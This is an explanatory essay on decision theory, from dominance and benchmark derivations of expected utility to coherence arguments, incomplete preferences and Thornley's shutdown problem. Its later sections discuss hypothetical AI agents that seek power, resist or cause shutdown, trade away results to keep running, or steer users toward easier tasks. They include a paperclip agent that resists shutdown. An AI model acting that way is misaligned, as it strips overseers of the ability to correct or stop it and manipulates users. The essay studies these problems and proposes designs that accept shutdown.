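The rules can be combined because someone who ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C ought to prefer A to C. For the walker, staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella to carry is worth 10. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.6, we can divide the possibilities into ten equally probable parts, six with rain and four without.

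| Act | Six rainy parts | Four dry parts |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 in each | 5 in each |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 in each | 10 in each |
| Leave the umbrella, after trade-offs | 4 in each | 4 in each |

By the trade-off rule, we can take 6 units from each dry part and use them to give 4 to each rainy part, so leaving the umbrella is exactly as good as getting 4 whatever happens. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever happens, so taking it is better by dominance.

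Easwaran proves that the rules yield every preference that expected utility theory does between acts with bounded outcomes, as long as the probabilities are finely divisible. The rules also rank some gambles that expected utility theory can't. For example, the St Petersburg gamble has an infinite expected value, and so does the same gamble with an extra coin toss that adds 3 units on heads and subtracts 1 on tails. A trade-off turns the extra toss into a sure gain of 1, so the second gamble is better.

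The dominance rule has to be cautious. Many people would also prefer an act that is better in some states and never worse, but this stronger rule can conflict with the trade-off rule. Suppose a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a line, and an act is worth 0 wherever it lands. One trade adds 1 unit on the left half, including the midpoint, and subtracts 1 elsewhere. A second trade adds 1 on the right half, including the midpoint, and subtracts 1 elsewhere. The changes cancel everywhere except at the midpoint, which gains 2. Both trades are fair, so the resulting act should be exactly as good as the original, even though it is better at one point and nowhere worse. Easwaran suspects that the stronger dominance rule is at fault.

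The probabilities can come from Joyce's accuracy argument, which also relies on dominance. This avoids the circularity of basing probabilities on preferences and then preferences on probabilities. The utilities are harder to account for. Easwaran assumes that some differences in value are equal, without explaining what in an agent's psychology makes them so, and concedes that the explanation may lead back to a representation theorem.

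The trade-off rule is the premise that excludes other ways of choosing. Buchak's agents reject it because, for them, a gain in a bad state can outweigh an equal loss in a good one. Easwaran suspects that a modified rule would lead to Buchak's theory instead. Carlsmith's argument relies on the same kind of premise. Someone who wanted to make sure that at least one person lived would think that moving Bob to ball 2 improved the gamble.

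### From averaging to expected utility

Schwarz also gives a short derivation that starts from Jeffrey's formula, on which the desirability of "A or B" is an average weighted by probability. For the walker it goes like this:

1. Leaving the umbrella amounts to making "wet, or dry and free" true.
2. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of that disjunction is the desirability of each outcome multiplied by its probability given the disjunction.
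3. If the walker leaves the umbrella, they get wet exactly when it rains, so the probability of getting wet is the probability of rain given that they leave it.
4. Leaving the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so this is just the probability of rain.
5. The desirability of leaving the umbrella is therefore (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, its expected utility.

Maximising expected utility then means choosing an act that one desires at least as much as any other, which is hard to dispute. Step 4 works only if the states are independent of the act. There is a separate problem about which probabilities an agent should use when others can predict its choice. But the main premise is in step 2. Jeffrey's formula is already a rule for averaging values by probability, and no axiom of probability theory requires desires to follow it. Someone who cares especially about the worst case would give "wet,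 or dry and free" a desirability below 4.

### Utility as the chance of beating a benchmark

If preferences were themselves probabilities, there would be no gap to bridge. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, show that one can describe expected utility without mentioning utility at all. Scale a utility function to run from 0 to 1. If it rises as outcomes improve, it has the mathematical form of a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no higher than a given level. So for some random benchmark V,

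u(x) = P(V is no better than x).

If V is independent of a lottery L, then

EU(L) = P(L turns out at least as good as V).

For the traveller, Amsterdam has a utility of 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1. The corresponding benchmark is Bangkok with probability 3/4 and Cardiff with probability 1/4. A lottery with a 10% chance of Amsterdam, 80% of Bangkok and 10% of Cardiff matches or beats the benchmark with probability (0.8 × 3/4) + 0.1 = 0.7, which is the lottery's expected utility.

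This interpretation puts beliefs and values on a single scale with a natural zero and unit. The difference in utility between two outcomes is the probability that the benchmark falls between them. The interpretation also offers an explanation of risk aversion, in which a cautious person's benchmark is most likely to be a poor outcome, so a modest result will probably meet it.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the benchmark could be what the person would get by opting out, a target the person is unsure of, or what someone in their position could fairly expect. They find none of these fully convincing. A traveller who likes Amsterdam best has a different benchmark and a different idea of what counts as beating it, and no evidence about the cities would show which traveller is right. The rule therefore still depends on the person's preferences, through the benchmark and the ranking of outcomes.

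When the target and the prospects are correlated, the approach can represent preferences that expected utility can't, as *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) notes. Suppose a fund manager wants to do at least as well as an index that will return either 10% or nothing, with equal probability. A fund that copies the index is certain to succeed. An independent fund with the same probability of each return has only a 75% chance, although the two funds are identical as lotteries. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2005) gives axioms for this more general theory, the most important of which is the sure-thing principle.

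### Reward as the log-probability of success

Control as inference applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, which trains agents by giving them numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how to add a yes-or-no variable for success to each step of a task. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) assumes that

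P(success | state, action) ∝ exp(r/λ),

where r is the reward and λ is a positive number. A smaller λ makes rewards matter more. Up to scale and a constant, the reward is then the logarithm of the probability of success. Logarithms are convenient here because rewards at successive steps add, while probabilities multiply. To choose its actions, the agent supposes that it succeeds at every step and infers which actions it probably took.

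Developers use a closely related objective to train language models. They start with a reference model π₀, which gives each possible answer y a probability, and look for a model π that maximises

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β·KL(π‖π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another, and β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. The solution is

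π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes it as a generalised update in which π₀ is the prior and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites J(π) as a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π*, so J(π) is highest when π equals π*.

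Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies B's weight by e² ≈ 7.4, and B's probability rises to 0.65 after normalization. If we swap the rewards, B's probability falls to 0.03. The prior and the updating rule are the same in both cases, so the preference must come from the reward. The exponential is used where Bayes' rule would use a likelihood, but it isn't based on any observation about which answer the model gave.

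Treating the two problems as one is useful in practice. According to the survey, any improvement in approximate inference methods can become a new way to train agents. Finding the best behaviour for given rewards and inferring the rewards from observed behaviour also become two questions about the same model.

Exact inference can favour the worse action when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky one has equal chances of 2 and −3, for an expected reward of −0.5. With λ = 1, the safe action gets a weight of 1 and the risky one a weight of (e² + e⁻³)/2 ≈ 3.7. If the two actions start out equally probable, an agent using exact inference chooses the risky one 79% of the time, because in assuming that it will succeed it also assumes that it will be lucky. The survey calls this optimism an artefact of exact inference.

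One repair lets the agent infer its own actions while keeping the probabilities of chance events fixed. The risky action's probability then drops to 38%, and as λ approaches zero the agent settles on the action with the highest expected reward. But this restriction doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The reason to add it is that we already wanted the agent to maximize expected reward. If the probability of success were proportional to the reward, as in the benchmark approach, exact inference would have ranked the two actions correctly without the restriction. Either way, someone has to decide how a reward translates into a probability of success.

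### Goals as expectations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats a goal as a kind of prediction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets it beside expected utility theory. In both, the agent has a model of how its actions lead to hidden states of the world, and how those states lead to observations. The agent's surprise at an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that observation. On receiving an observation x, the agent adopts the belief q, from those it can represent, that minimises the free energy

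F(q, x) = KL(q‖exact Bayesian belief) − log P(x).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so minimising F brings q as close as possible to what Bayes' rule would give. To choose a plan, the agent also needs a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. The score of a plan is its expected free energy,

G(plan) = (expected value of −log g(x)) − (expected information about the hidden state),

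added up over future steps. Lower scores are better. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold would surprise it, so it puts on a coat.

If we set u(x) = log g(x), the first term is minus the expected utility, and any bounded utility function on observations can be written this way. The difference lies in the information term. An expected utility maximiser values information for the better decisions it makes possible, whereas an active inference agent values it directly, which can lead it to choose differently. Suppose the creature's goal distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, and it can always tell which it feels.

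| Plan | Chance of being warm | Expected surprise | Expected information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick coat | 1 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Thin jacket | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| No coat | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The jacket has the best score because it matches the goal distribution exactly. But an expected utility maximiser who prefers warmth to cold would rank certain warmth above a 90% chance of it. The agent also need not take the plan with the best score. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the scores determine a belief about which plan to follow, with each plan's probability proportional to exp(−G). Here that gives the jacket 40%, the coat 36% and going without 24%.

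The theory's main attraction is that it uses the same kind of calculation for perceiving, exploring and acting. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as combining Bayesian decision theory with the theory of how to design informative experiments. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) derives planning from minimising a single free energy, once the agent's model includes extra priors for its preferences and for seeking information.

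Those preferences can't come from the agent's ordinary predictions. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025), designers generally have to specify the goal distribution in advance, because these agents usually cannot learn what they should do.

Torresan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of distribution matters. They trained four groups of ten agents, differing only in their goal distributions, to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. When the distribution favoured one particular square at each step, all ten agents reached the far corner in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents whose distribution favoured only the final square made more mistakes but discovered all six shortest routes.

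Calling a goal a prediction therefore doesn't remove the difference between believing and wanting. If the creature expects to be warm and finds itself cold, it should revise its beliefs about the weather or its coat. Its goal distribution stays the same and gives it a reason to find a warmer coat.

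## Do the axioms show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI's preferences will. According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates the axioms will waste things it values, so an agent capable enough to avoid waste will come to satisfy them. AI safety researchers have used such arguments since about 2007, often in arguing that advanced AI will seek power and resist being switched off.

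### Paying to go in circles

Suppose someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that this person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Money pumps, the usual argument for transitivity, exploit cycles like this one. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, accepts free swaps to onion and then back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Keeping that slice would have saved the penny, so the diner has followed a dominated strategy. Any consistent ranking of the toppings prevents the loss, so the argument gives no reason to prefer any particular topping.

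Yudkowsky gives a similar argument for independence, using a version of Allais's choices. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch has two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90% chance. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets the option the switch is set to or nothing. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back to A.

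This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A person who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, since it would buy nothing. Pumps therefore have to be judged against agents that can plan, although foresight does not remove every problem with violating independence, as Buchak's agent showed.

### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
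2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Premise 1 requires only that the agent would follow a dominated strategy in some situation, even if that situation never arises. Yudkowsky also makes premise 2 easier to accept by not requiring perfect coherence, which usually takes too much computation. People are unlikely to notice mistakes that a much more capable machine has failed to detect in itself, so the machine will look coherent to them. Yudkowsky therefore recommends expected utility as the default description of an advanced AI, at least approximately and barring special cases.

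Yudkowsky supports premise 1 with many separate results rather than a single proof. He argues that these results, including Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem, all point to probabilities and utilities, and that no rival theory has comparable support. The essay's demonstrations are informal, and a footnote says that none of them would count as a proof in mathematics.

### What the theorems say about waste

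In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) reviewed the results that people cite for premise 1 and found that none of them states it.

| Result | What it says | Why it does not establish premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | They do not mention dominated strategies |
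| Dutch book theorem | Credences that violate the probability laws lead to sure losses | It restricts credences, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Credences that meet certain conditions match probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated decision rules maximise expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

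Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result directly from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley finds that the derivation overlooks completeness and continuity. Someone who has never formed a view on whether they prefer onion or pineapple has no cycle in their preferences but also lacks a complete ranking.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who defends coherence arguments, agrees with part of this. In a review posted under Yudkowsky's essay, he called it debatable whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a coherence theorem. That theorem takes probabilities as given, while Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem derive them. Wentworth thinks that critics who know only the older theorem object to assumptions that the better ones avoid. This is a fair complaint about probabilities, but the other theorems still assume completeness. Savage assumes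 it in P1, and Wald assumes it by giving every outcome a numerical loss.

Thornley's title annoyed many readers. Several said that a coherence theorem is any result showing that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property, and that such theorems plainly exist. One compared the post to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that people may use the name as they like, but that on the broader definition the theorems don't support the conclusion about AI. This seems right, and premise 1 still has no proof under either definition.

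The axioms could still be true even though the theorem doesn't prove them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a money-pump argument for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. These arguments rely on assumptions about how agents make a sequence of choices, and those for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

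### Indifference and gaps

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. It may choose one without preferring it, either because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which it regards neither option as at least as good as the other.

Small improvements distinguish indifference from a lack of preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. Now suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may well still have no preference. If they had been indifferent, they would now prefer the egg.

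*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) calls gaps like this ubiquitous in ordinary life and argues that decision theory should be revised to offer some advice to people who have them. The mathematics of incomplete preferences is well understood. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and finds that an agent's preferences then fit a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The agent prefers one option to another when it scores higher on every member of the set.

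For the egg and the album, two utility functions are enough to illustrate this:

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A: the egg and a dollar | 10 | 3 |
| A−: the egg alone | 9 | 2 |
| B: the album | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so the agent prefers A. Only one function ranks B above A, and only one ranks B above A−, so the agent has a gap between B and A and between B and A−.

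### A money pump for completeness

Ruth Chang suggested the following money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. The agent starts with A and knows in advance which trades it will be offered.

1. It may keep A or swap it for B. It doesn't prefer A, so it may swap.
2. It may keep B or swap it for A−. It doesn't prefer B, so it may swap again.

The agent's preferences allow each swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with only the egg, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

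Its preferences didn't require them either. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it swapped A for B, and it considers A− worse than A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to take something worse than another option still open to it, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now faces B and C. Suppose also that the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, and so forces the agent to take C, although it prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both options left after giving up A were therefore worse than A, so an agent with foresight would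 have kept A.

The original rule can fail when the agent learns something new after making a choice. Suppose someone turns down $40 because they would rather have a lottery ticket, and the ticket turns out to be worthless. If they are then offered $39 for it, they would have to refuse under the original rule, because $39 is worse than the $40 they turned down. After a reader pointed out a case of this kind, Thornley limited the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since the earlier choice.

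Gustafsson also has a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to take the losing path. It assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what one can still reach. An AI that follows Thornley's rule violates this principle, and avoids a loss by doing so. When it chooses between the album and the bare egg, it lets the dollar affect its choice, which may seem odd because the dollar is gone. But to predict that advanced AI will have complete preferences, one would have to assume that no advanced AI will choose in this way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further than Thornley and count the rule's success as evidence against separability as a standard of rationality too.

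Other trading rules do worse. In 2019 Wentworth described an agent that prefers whichever of two pizzas it already has and never trades one for the other. It trades only for something it strictly prefers, which protects it from the pump above. But suppose it has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which is A with an extra dollar. It refuses the first swap and ends with A when it could have had A+. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract Wentworth's earlier view and conclude that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. But the example shows that this agent's trading rule is too short-sighted, because an agent with the same preferences that looked ahead would make both swaps.

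### Do the gaps close anyway?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the defence into a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any plan that its preferences currently allow and that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. In the egg example, keeping A beats the plan of swapping twice from the start, so the agent never swaps twice.

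Petersen proves that agents following this rule are invulnerable even when outcomes are uncertain. The result holds for agents that reason backwards from the last choice and for agents that settle on a plan and stick to it. It also holds for agents that make a new plan at each step, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Their preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

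These theorems refute premise 1 as a claim about preferences. But Wentworth and Lorell also argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. For example, suppose an agent judges options by two utility functions and is offered two trades. One adds 3 to the first utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the agent refuses each trade because it makes something worse, it misses a gain of 2 in each utility. If it takes both, it behaves like an agent with a single utility function that weights the two in any ratio between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1.

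This holds generally, by the same geometric argument as Wald's theorem. If an agent can randomise between finitely many plans, any plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions. That weighted sum is itself a utility function, so when an agent with incomplete preferences follows an unbeaten plan for a whole series of choices, an observer who sees only its behaviour can describe it as maximising expected utility.

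A commenter on Petersen's post argues that under the rule, the agent somehow picks one plan from many at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences consistent with that plan, so the gaps close immediately instead of gradually. In a part of the post written with Eric Chen, Petersen had distinguished between what an agent's preferences allow and what the agent happens to do. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but its preferences have not changed, and they equally allowed it to go to the water.

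The comment gives the better forecast once the mule is walking. Before it starts, though, a single utility function would wrongly predict that one destination is ruled out, or that a slightly larger bale of hay would decide which way the mule goes. Two copies of the mule might also go different ways.

The comment's point applies less well to an agent that doesn't know what choices lie ahead. Suppose it gives up A for B, believing that this is its last decision, and then someone unexpectedly offers it A−. To avoid ending up with something worse than A, it must now treat B as better than A−, although it had no preference between them. Past choices can therefore close some gaps in its preferences. Petersen proves that this has limits when comparability is transitive, so that options fall into groups and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups. No matter how the agent's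 options grow, its choice remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups. For example, if it can't compare heirlooms with holidays, it may learn to reject inferior heirlooms and holidays, but it never has to rank the best heirloom against the best holiday.

Thornley accepts that an agent with a wide enough variety of past decisions must act as if its preferences were complete, but adds that an agent may take a very long time to reach that point, or may never reach it.

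### Would an advanced AI fill the gaps itself?

One critic of Thornley's post asked for a realistic case of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader suggested three:

- An AI might find it too expensive to compare everything with everything else.
- It might learn its values from people and copy their gaps.
- Its developers might train it to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade it is offered.

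On the other side, another commenter expected an advanced AI to think about the egg and the album until it had decided which was worth more, at least when the stakes were high. Others noted that it is easy to make an agent's incomplete preferences complete by selecting one utility function from its set and discarding the rest, and that the resulting agent may be simpler.

This shows that an AI could complete its preferences, but it gives the AI little reason to. An agent that follows Petersen's rule loses nothing by its own standards. Completing its preferences would also commit it to trading one thing it cares about for another at a rate it has never endorsed. Developers might still prefer complete preferences because they are easier to specify or train, but the axioms don't bear on that prediction about engineering.

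Even an agent that tries to obey the axioms may not have enough computing time to maximise its utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can find choices in a reasonable time that both obey the axioms and maximise the function. The agent can approximate the maximum if it violates the axioms, or it can obey them and give up on getting close to the maximum. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An AI that loses a few cents a year to inconsistencies might reasonably decide not to spend millions of dollars on the computation needed to remove them.

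### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that we would learn very little from the coherence argument even if it succeeded. It would show that advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility, but any behaviour can be represented in that way. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches at every moment, and 0 to every other history. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Bales and the AI researcher Richard Ngo make the same kind of objection.

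The same difficulty led Broome to limit how finely one may describe outcomes. Thornley uses it to answer readers who said that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour. Suppose an AI pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but it has no such reason if they are about sequences of trades. Thornley concludes that we can't predict anything from a coherence argument without specifying what the agent's preferences are about.

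Defenders reply that they mean utilities over simpler outcomes. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth told Shah that every system can be described as a maximiser only if outcomes are defined in an uninteresting way. Coherence theorems are informative when an agent has resources, such as money, that it can spend on other things it wants.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives the budget saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who funds the transplant and turns down the machine could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by buying the machine instead. If no such rearrangement is possible, the administrator behaves as if a life had a consistent price, apart from complications when an option is too large for the budget.

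That is a substantive conclusion, and it depends on the premise that only the number of lives matters. If the administrator also cares about keeping a promise to the transplant patient, the original spending may not be wasteful. In reply to Wentworth, Shah said his point had always been that an argument starting from coherence over histories needs further assumptions to support any conclusion about AI risk.

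The difficulty also affects attempts to test the theory. In an online exchange, *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant asks what observation could count against von Neumann and Morgenstern's formalism, rather than show that some agent doesn't obey it. Another answers that expected utility has made informative predictions in economics, though it has also been badly wrong. Economists could make those predictions because they assumed that people want things like money and goods. Someone using the theory to predict an AI's behaviour also has to assume what the AI wants, with much less experience to go on.

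### A pressure of unknown strength

A weaker claim survives these objections. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Katja Grace, concludes that there is some pressure on AI systems to become more coherent. For the pressure to change a system from within, the system must meet roughly four conditions:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may involve many preferences at once.
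- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- It regards the loss as a reason to change, instead of concluding that the trades must have been good because each one was.
- It can alter its own preferences.

An outside party such as the developer could also make the change. But the developer would be trying to make the AI do what the developer wants, and might care about coherence only as part of that.

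AI Impacts also replies to Shah that a coherent agent could in principle want only to twitch, but that removing inconsistencies from an ordinary agent is unlikely to produce such an agent. Imagine a creature that will trade a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen, in either direction. It may give fifteen blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one back for ten, losing five. The natural repair is to settle on a single rate of about twelve. The creature then wants much the same things as before and gets more of them. It is hard to see why the repair would give it an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin or to make some exact sequence of trades.

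More coherent agents would therefore tend to look more goal-directed. AI Impacts compares an incoherent agent to a car that two people with different destinations keep taking turns driving, and that would get further with either of them driving alone.

This is plausible for agents that already want ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. But the pressure is only to avoid waste, and the creature can do that without settling on a single exchange rate. It could instead remember that it gave fifteen blue balls for the red one and refuse to trade it for fewer. This is Thornley's rule, and it leaves the creature's preferences incomplete. Keeping such a memory takes resources, as one of Thornley's commenters pointed out, so which method takes fewer may depend on how the system works. AI Impacts does not estimate how strong the pressure is, and accepts that it may often be too weak to matter.

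### From coherence to dangerous goals

Even a strong pressure towards coherence would not by itself make an AI dangerous, since the axioms allow any aims at all. Getting from coherence to an AI that takes control from people requires at least these further premises:

- The AI has preferences about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or answers.
- Those preferences extend well beyond its assigned task, in scope and in time.
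- Gaining resources, or continuing to run, would help it to satisfy them.
- Satisfying them would conflict with what people want.
- The AI is capable enough to succeed even if people try to stop it.

The third premise has the most formal support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that, for a wide range of utility functions with no time limit, expected utility maximisers seek power over their environment. They also cite work showing that such agents avoid being shut down if they know a shutdown button exists. The time limit matters because an AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to secure its existence next year.

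The first two premises fail for many useful systems. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without having any goals beyond the board. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most existing AI systems are best understood as tools of this sort, because they stop when they find an answer or run out of time, and don't represent the conditions for stopping. The researchers add that companies want assistants that work across many tasks and represent themselves and their users as part of the world.

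In an assistant like that, coherence could cause trouble even if the goal for each task is harmless. Suppose its utility is the sum of the rewards it earns over time, and the reward depends on which instruction it is following, with 10 for completing an easy request and 4 for a hard one. Within each task it tries to do what the user asked. But because it can compare rewards across tasks, it also has a reason to persuade the user to ask for easier things.

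## Could an AI with incomplete preferences be useful and still accept shutdown?

An assistant that compares rewards across tasks has a reason to care which task it gets, and similarly, an agent that compares all possible futures usually has a reason to care whether someone switches it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) treats this as the puzzle of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley assigns the puzzle to a third branch of decision theory, the study of how we want artificial agents to choose and how to make them choose that way.

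### Leave, prevent or cause

Suppose an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or without one. Thornley's first theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option set independence | Which of two lotteries the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is available. |
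| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step, and judges its present actions by that. |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to influence the button. |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference to the agent. |
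| Transitivity | The same as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one. |

The theorem states that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the future without one, and to cause it if it prefers the future with one.

For example, a research agent whose goal is to discover facts might have found two and expect to find three more if it keeps running.

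| Action | Chance of a press | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 5) = 4.7 |
| Leave | 0.5 | (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 5) = 3.5 |
| Cause | 0.9 | (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) = 2.3 |

The proof works without the averages because all three actions are mixtures of the same two futures, and by the last assumption the agent wants the mixture that makes its preferred future most likely.

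The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures, but completeness limits how often an agent can lack a preference. Suppose the research agent can discover between zero and five facts in a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between two runs only by being indifferent. Say it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. It prefers three facts in a long run to two in a long run, so it must also prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. That allows at most six ties, so the agent has a preference about at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. Thornley's second theorem generalises this argument.

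Thornley's third theorem gives a reason to doubt that the losses from interfering with the button would deter the agent. Suppose the agent would rather find five facts today and five tomorrow than six today and two tomorrow, which takes only a little patience. If it also prefers six today and two tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown, transitivity implies that it would give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. If it prefers shutting down, a parallel argument shows that it would give up facts to bring shutdown about. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to prevent or cause shutdown.

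### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. The agent has preferences between many futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between futures in which it shuts down at different times. It can prefer five facts to four in a long run without having any preference between a long run and a short one, however many facts each contains. The lack of preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album was the same kind of gap, and an agent with such gaps can avoid money pumps by remembering what it has turned down.

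Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that prefers X to Y always chooses X, and an agent that lacks a preference between them chooses at random. This seems to imply that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that, outside simple tests, no action determines when the agent will shut down. Whatever a competent agent does, it assigns some probability to shutdown at every possible time, so resisting only shifts probability from one time to another.

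To predict what the agent will do about such shifts, Thornley adds a condition called neutrality, under which an agent that has no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if a wheel at an ice cream shop picks your free flavour and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

Suppose training goes wrong and produces an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting:

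| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time. Resisting yields one fewer paperclip in each column, so the agent allows shutdown.

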